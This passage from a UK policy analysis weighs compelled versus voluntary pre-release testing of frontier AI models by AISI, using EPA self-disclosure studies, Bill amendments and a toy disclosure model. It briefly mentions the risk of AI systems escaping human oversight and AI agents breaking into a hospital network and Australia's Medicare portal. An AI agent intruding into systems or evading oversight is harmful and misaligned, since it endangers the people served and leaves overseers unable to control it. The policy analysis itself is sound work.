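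The separation has never been complete. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require organisations to report serious incidents to their regulator and the NCSC at the same time. The NCSC would then receive some information that companies had to provide by law, as well as what they chose to share. Ministers apparently did not think this would ruin its relationship with victims, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that any legal duty connected to AISI would lose it developers' trust.

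Organisations still ask the NCSC for help even though the law requires them to report breaches to other bodies. This shows that a trusted adviser can work alongside a regulator with real powers, but not that the adviser could hold those powers itself. It also does not show how much victims leave out when they ask for help.

The biggest difference is that the NCSC's callers are victims. They urgently want its help against a common enemy, and they mostly disclose what a criminal did to them. A developer talking to AISI is describing a danger in its own product, and candour might delay a profitable launch. There are also only a few frontier developers, so AISI would lose information about a large part of the frontier if a major one stopped talking to it. If a major company stopped calling the NCSC, the centre would still learn about attacks from thousands of others.

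### When American factories turned themselves in

The best statistical evidence on how candid companies are under threat of punishment comes from pollution regulation. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or greatly reduced the punitive part of the fine for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. A company can decline to take part and hope that no inspector finds its violations.

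*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short, a law professor, and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School, studied which facilities reported their own violations under the programme. Facilities that had recently been through inspections or other enforcement were more likely to report than those that had not. Facilities were also more likely to report if the agency had offered them immunity for what they disclosed.

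The strong claim predicts the opposite, at least for enforcement. Its defenders could answer that inspectors go to the worst facilities, which have the most to confess. Short and Toffel adjusted statistically for differences between facilities, but no study of this kind can fully remove the problem, because regulators do not choose whom to inspect at random.

Their later paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), is more encouraging for ministers. It tracked American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had poor records. They also did better when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies seemed to take promises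 made under direct threat less seriously.

Companies may also report minor violations while withholding serious ones. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared violations that companies had reported under the EPA's programme with those the agency had found itself. The self-reported violations were typically minor, often failures to file paperwork. A regulator that judged openness by the number of reports would have thought companies very open, even if they were withholding their worst problems. An AI law that rewarded disclosure could easily lead developers to do the same, reporting many small flaws but saying little about a flaw that might stop a launch.

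The size of these effects in American factories would be a poor guide to AI, but the reason for them probably carries over. Companies disclose problems when they think someone will find out anyway. The EPA had clear limits on discharges and inspectors who could recognise a violation. Finding problems in AI depends on skilled testers with good access, which Britain has in AISI and the Commission has only begun to build. If a developer expects AISI to find a flaw, it has some reason to disclose it first, even though AISI cannot impose a fine. Even the threat of a large fine gives a developer little reason to disclose a flaw it expects the regulator to miss.

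The EPA's experience is a better guide to whether companies will admit known failures than to whether their engineers will share a suspicion, which is the sort of candour AISI values most. A factory manager who reports a leak knows that it happened and that it broke a rule, but an engineer with an odd result from a half-trained model may not know whether anything is wrong, and no rule may apply. Factories also cannot easily leave the country that inspects them, while a foreign developer can launch elsewhere first.

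## Whether a power held in reserve would damage cooperation

Parliament could compromise between relying on goodwill and making every test compulsory. Developers would keep giving AISI their models by agreement, but ministers would have a reserve power to compel access, which they could use only if cooperation failed. Most developers would never receive a formal demand. To keep developers talking openly to testers, the law would also need a protected-use rule, so that the government could not use what a company had told testers to punish it.

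The compromise fails if companies become guarded as soon as the power exists, even if ministers never use it. Companies would then be somewhat less candid with AISI every week, in return for a power that might matter once in several years. In October 2026 the government proposed something like a reserve power, though for a narrower purpose than testing new models.

### The October amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which make operators of essential services protect their computer systems. At first, the Bill had little to do with frontier AI. According to Westminster Brief, a government speech in the Lords on 14 July listed the businesses it would add, including large data centres, firms that manage electricity flows to smart appliances, and companies that run other organisations' IT. The Bill would also cover "critical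 suppliers" that the authorities designate, according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* shows that Narayan defended this "tight" scope in January on the grounds that the rules were for services whose failure would put lives at risk.

In the July debate, parliamentarians criticised the narrow scope as an omission, complaining that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", as Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. By 4 September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

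On 12 October, the day after news broke that the White House had stopped objecting to British tests, Narayan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament, that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. He promised to consider changes to the Bill, and the Cabinet Office quoted him as saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." It said the changes might cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the risk of AI systems escaping human oversight.

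The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as finding out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. But Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that did not comply.

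The two descriptions are compatible. Investigators would struggle to explain why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network without examining the agent, and a company with something to hide may refuse to let them. But a power to investigate incidents would mostly give testers access after something had gone wrong, whereas AISI's agreements are meant to let them find problems beforehand.

The amendment reaches developers through their customers. Smith explains that the Bill could treat an AI developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. The same could happen to the developer of an open-weight model that such a company builds on. A regulator must designate critical suppliers, so a developer would presumably be free of these duties until then. This is narrower than a power over every AI company in the world, but a popular model will have customers in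 many essential services, so the largest developers could all qualify.

This is a poor route to testing before release, because a model that nobody outside the company has used cannot yet be critical to a power station. A regulator might be able to designate a developer because of an existing model and then ask to see the next one, but that would depend on how ministers drafted the detailed rules. Requiring a developer to run its own tests is also a much weaker requirement than making it give AISI the model.

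Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to scrutinise the amendment. Whatever Parliament decided that day would have had little immediate effect on companies, because secondary legislation and a consultation with industry were still to follow, according to Telecompaper. Politicians did not talk afterwards as though AISI had gained a right of access to unreleased models. In November the business committee still listed the absence of such a right among the gaps in British policy, and in December Jonathan Reynolds argued against creating a legal duty to test, which he would be unlikely to do if his own government had just created one.

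### Other reserve powers in the same Bill

The government had already proposed a different kind of reserve power in September. Its amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* would let ministers order an operator of essential services to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product if using the product could threaten national security. The power would cover products from suppliers outside Britain as well, because the order would bind the operator.

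This is easier to enforce than an order to a company in San Francisco and might give ministers some influence over testing. They could threaten to bar electricity companies from using a developer's new model until AISI had examined it. But the amendments do not mention AI testing, and ministers would have to consider each order necessary and proportionate to a security risk. A developer that cared little about those customers could also ignore the threat.

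The safeguards in these amendments would suit a power over testing fairly well. Ministers would have to consult both the customer and the supplier where practicable, give reasons and allow a reasonable time to comply. But they could skip the consultation, withhold the reasons and keep the whole order secret if national security required it. If ministers could demand models in secret too, Parliament would struggle to tell whether they were using the power as a last resort or routinely.

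Other proposals went further. An amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones referred to a new clause called "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". An institute with all these powers would be the punitive regulator that defenders of cooperation fear, because its engineers' questions to companies would also be gathering evidence for enforcement.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* proposes "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Sobel is a Labour MP, and the campaign group ControlAI hosts the text. The proposal is a true reserve power, but it covers the operation of AI rather than testing. It would probably harm candour less than a power over testing, because an engineer who mentions an odd result has little reason to expect that it will lead to a data centre being shut down. But it would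 not help AISI get access to a model before launch.

### Whether cooperation has changed since October

There is no public sign that the amendment made developers less cooperative. Five days after the government tabled it, the Treasury announced OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits for the new biosecurity laboratory, and in November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

This is weak evidence that a reserve power is harmless. The companies had probably agreed the credits before they saw the amendment, and they may have doubted that it would ever apply to unreleased models. They also faced a consultation, which was a good time to show that they did not need regulating.

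Crediting the amendment with any improvement would be just as wrong. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI had already resumed testing by 12 October, on models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House's change of position the day before is a much better explanation. Muncaster writes that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States, but this seems too broad, since the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two American models in September.

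If cooperation declines in 2027, the cause could be something other than the reserve power. American agencies may take longer over their own reviews. Developers may attach stricter conditions to deep access after the break-ins of summer 2026, or become more nervous about lawsuits. Ministers had also been hinting at new powers since early September, so companies may have adjusted before there was any amendment.

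Comparing AISI with American testers would help separate these causes. If AISI got less time with new models while private American testers such as METR got as much as before, nervousness about safety testing in general would probably not be the cause. Washington's reviews still could be, so it would also help to know whether testers in allied countries without such a law had lost time too. Candour is harder to measure, but AISI could count the problems that developers volunteer before and after a law is passed.

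### An illustrative model of disclosure

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates why people can reasonably disagree about a reserve power, but it cannot show how companies actually behave.

Suppose a developer knows about a problem in its model and is deciding whether to tell AISI. If it does, it gets help from the testers worth B, but sharing costs it c in staff time, embarrassment or delay. There is also a chance q that sharing leads to a sanction, which would cost the company S. If it conceals the problem, there is a chance d that someone finds out and it pays a penalty P. The developer volunteers the finding when

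B − c − qS > −dP

The left side is what the company can expect from sharing, and the right side is what it can expect from concealing. Let B be 2, S be 12 and P be 20. Sharing an easy finding subtracts 1 from the company's payoff, and sharing a hard one, which would delay a launch, subtracts 3.

| Arrangement | q | d | Sharing an easy finding | Sharing a hard finding | Concealing | What AISI hears about |
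|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill, with no penalties | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Easy finding only |
| Regulator that also punishes | 0.3 | 0.1 | −2.6 | −4.6 | −2 | Neither |
| Reserve power with protected use | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −2 | Both |
| Regulator that also punishes, with better detection | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2.6 | −4.6 | −6 | Both |

When access depends on goodwill, a company values the testers' help enough to share a minor finding, but not enough to share one that would delay a launch. AISI therefore hears about minor problems and misses the most important one, as supporters of a law fear.

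If the regulator also punishes, the company stops sharing even the easy finding, because the expected sanction for speaking up (3.6) is higher than the expected penalty for keeping quiet (2). Defenders of cooperation predict this result, and they are right under these conditions.

With a reserve power and protected use, the expected sanction for disclosing falls to 0.6 while concealment remains as risky as before, so the company shares both findings. It also shares both with the punishing regulator if the chance of catching concealment rises from 10% to 30%, because concealing then carries a higher expected sanction than disclosing.

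So a law could make companies more or less candid, depending on how well it separates testing from punishment and how likely someone is to detect concealment. It works best when the separation is strong and detection is likely. With q at 0.05 and d at 0.3, the company would share anything that cost it less than 7.4.

However, small changes in the assumptions would reverse the reserve power's success in the table. The company would keep the hard finding to itself if the chance of detection fell from 10% to 7%, or if it thought the chance of a sanction for sharing was 10% instead of 5%. A promise of protection might therefore achieve very little if the company's lawyers only half believe it.

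A power to demand a model does not punish a company for keeping quiet about a flaw. If Parliament created only that power, the penalty P would be zero and AISI would get just the easy finding, as it does under goodwill. The reserve power in the table does better because it comes with a duty to disclose serious problems the company knows about. Many people who favour a reserve power may not realise that they also need this more intrusive rule.

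Even that duty would not cover an engineer's hunch, which nobody could prove. In the model, d is then zero, so a law can only discourage sharing. Under goodwill, the company shares any hunch that costs it less than 2 to share. Under the reserve power, that limit falls to 1.4 because a small risk of a sanction remains. AISI would lose some informal hints but have a better chance of hearing about the serious flaws that companies have confirmed.

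Detection depends partly on AISI's own access, which is fixed in the model. If developers responded to the new law by giving testers less to look at, d would fall and the hard finding could disappear again. Good testers and better monitoring inside companies raise d. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory incident reporting needs proper oversight of what agents are doing as they run. She cited the case of an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells security products, but the example is a good one, because a company cannot volunteer a problem it has not noticed, whatever the value of P.

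### What protected use would have to cover

In the Lords list of September, three Conservative peers proposed that ministers consult on an amnesty for organisations that report ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Under the amnesty, an organisation could report in confidence without triggering its other reporting duties, a regulatory investigation, or civil or criminal liability for itself or its officers.

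An amnesty this wide would be hard to defend for AI developers, because they would be reporting dangers in their own products. If one of those dangers later hurt someone, immunity from civil claims would leave that person without compensation. A narrower rule could stop regulators from fining a company over what it disclosed but let injured people sue. That would be fairer, but lawyers would still have one of their main reasons for advising a company to stay silent.

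Parliament would also have to decide what happens when a tip leads to evidence. Suppose an engineer mentions an odd result, and AISI builds a test that confirms it. If the law protects only the remark, a regulator could still fine the company based on the test, and the engineer would have been wiser to say nothing. But protecting everything that follows from the remark would let a company gain immunity by vaguely disclosing every possible flaw at the start. A workable rule might protect a specific disclosure if the company makes it before testers find the problem and then fixes the problem. Deliberate concealment and false statements should lose protection.

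Even with protection from fines, disclosure could still hurt a company, because the government might warn the public or press the company to delay. The model represents this harm as the cost c. Protected use deliberately leaves c unchanged, because testing would have little point if companies could prevent anyone from acting on a danger by reporting it.

A British promise would also have to hold after the information left Britain. Telecompaper reports that the government intends to limit international sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The European Economic Area includes the whole EU, where the Commission can fine developers, so a company that was safe from punishment in Britain might still worry about being punished in the EU. AISI could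 choose to share disclosures only with governments that accept the same limits on their use, but it would then warn some allies late.

The rule should be in the Act itself, because a developer's lawyers would put little trust in protection that the next minister could weaken without a new Act. As drafted in September, the Bill let ministers amend parts of the eventual Act by regulation, including the parts that set how Parliament scrutinises some codes of practice. A Lords committee that examines such powers objected, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing some of them, according to the UK Parliament list.

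The effect on cooperation would also depend on how separate AISI is from whoever holds the power. One government amendment would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, normally the senior minister in AISI's parent department, the Cabinet Office, exercise the Bill's national security powers. If Parliament gave a testing power to the same minister, developers who confided in AISI would be confiding in that minister's own staff. A separate regulator, which the business committee prefers, would avoid this, but AISI would still need firm rules about what it could tell its own minister.

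### Why defenders of cooperation might still object

A cautious company might not believe that the power will stay in reserve. Today's ministers may intend to use it only after an outright refusal, but a new government could treat slow replies as a refusal. A company with this worry would prepare for the stricter government from the start, and have lawyers sit in on conversations that engineers now have alone.

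Parliament could reduce this worry by defining precisely in the Act what counts as a failure to cooperate. It might let ministers demand a model only if a developer had refused a written request, missed an agreed date or given testers a different version from the one it released. Precise conditions would reassure companies that cooperate, but other companies could also see the least they must do to avoid triggering the power. Some would no doubt do only that, for example by handing over the right model on the agreed day but answering no questions about it.

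Smith argues more broadly that Britain depends on American models to defend itself, because it has no developer of its own that makes general-purpose frontier models. In October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Delaying such tools in Britain could give attackers elsewhere a head start.

A reserve power should cause fewer delays than a routine duty to submit every model, because a developer that cooperates has nothing extra to do before launch. This is the compromise's main advantage over compulsory testing. Smith's criticism of the October amendment mostly does not apply here, because Smith objects to very broad discretion and a power with narrow conditions would leave ministers much less of it. Vague wording would bring back the risk of delay, since a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies to it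 may well postpone a launch while its lawyers find out, even if no minister ever intended to use the power. Baker likewise thinks that the success of incident reporting will depend on which organisations the law covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incidents".

Some cooperation may also depend on developers feeling that they chose it. A research team that works with AISI because it likes the work may become less generous once the work is partly a way of avoiding a legal demand. The model leaves this out, because in it the company weighs only gains and losses. In the study of American factories, companies took promises less seriously if they had made them under threat, which suggests that the effect could be real. This is a reason to keep the power separate from everyday testing, and perhaps to give AISI's staff no part in deciding when to use it.

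### Why supporters of a stronger law might object

Reserve powers tend to be slow. Before using one, ministers would have to establish that cooperation had failed, consult the company and give it time to respond, and by then the model would often have been released. A week after Mythos 5.1 launched, the public learned that AISI had missed it, and this process might have added several more weeks.

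Ministers could find out earlier that cooperation was failing if the law required developers to tell AISI when they plan to release a frontier model and when a near-final version will be ready. If no agreement on testing was in place by, say, 20 working days before launch, ministers could act in time. But giving this notice would be a routine legal duty for every frontier developer. A reserve power that works quickly is therefore slightly less of a compromise than it sounds, and some defenders of cooperation would object to it for that reason.

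Ministers might also be too reluctant to use the power. Every use would start a public dispute with a company whose cooperation AISI still needs, and possibly with the American government. If developers expected ministers to impose the penalty for concealment only half the time, its effective value in the model would fall from 20 to 10, and the hard finding would again stay secret. An independent body could decide when the conditions are met, which would give ministers less opportunity to avoid using the power, but it could do little about an American order forbidding the company to comply.

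In many cases a developer would give testers inadequate access rather than refuse it outright. It can allow only ordinary use of the model, or give testers three days when they need fifteen. To cover these cases, the Act would have to set minimum standards for the length and depth of testing, and AISI would have to say publicly when a company had not met them. Any reluctance to embarrass developers would then matter even more, because no one could use the power if AISI stayed silent.

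The most dangerous findings are the hardest to obtain under any of these arrangements. In the model, a company facing the reserve power shares a finding only if sharing costs it less than 3.4. Sharing a flaw that forced it to cancel a product could cost far more. If the cost were 10 and the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 86, more than four times the figure in the table. Parliament could set very large fines for hiding a catastrophic danger, but companies would have to believe that ministers would impose them. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would bring the penalty down to just over 17, below the figure in the table, but testers would need to see much more of a model and its records than AISI is known to have seen.
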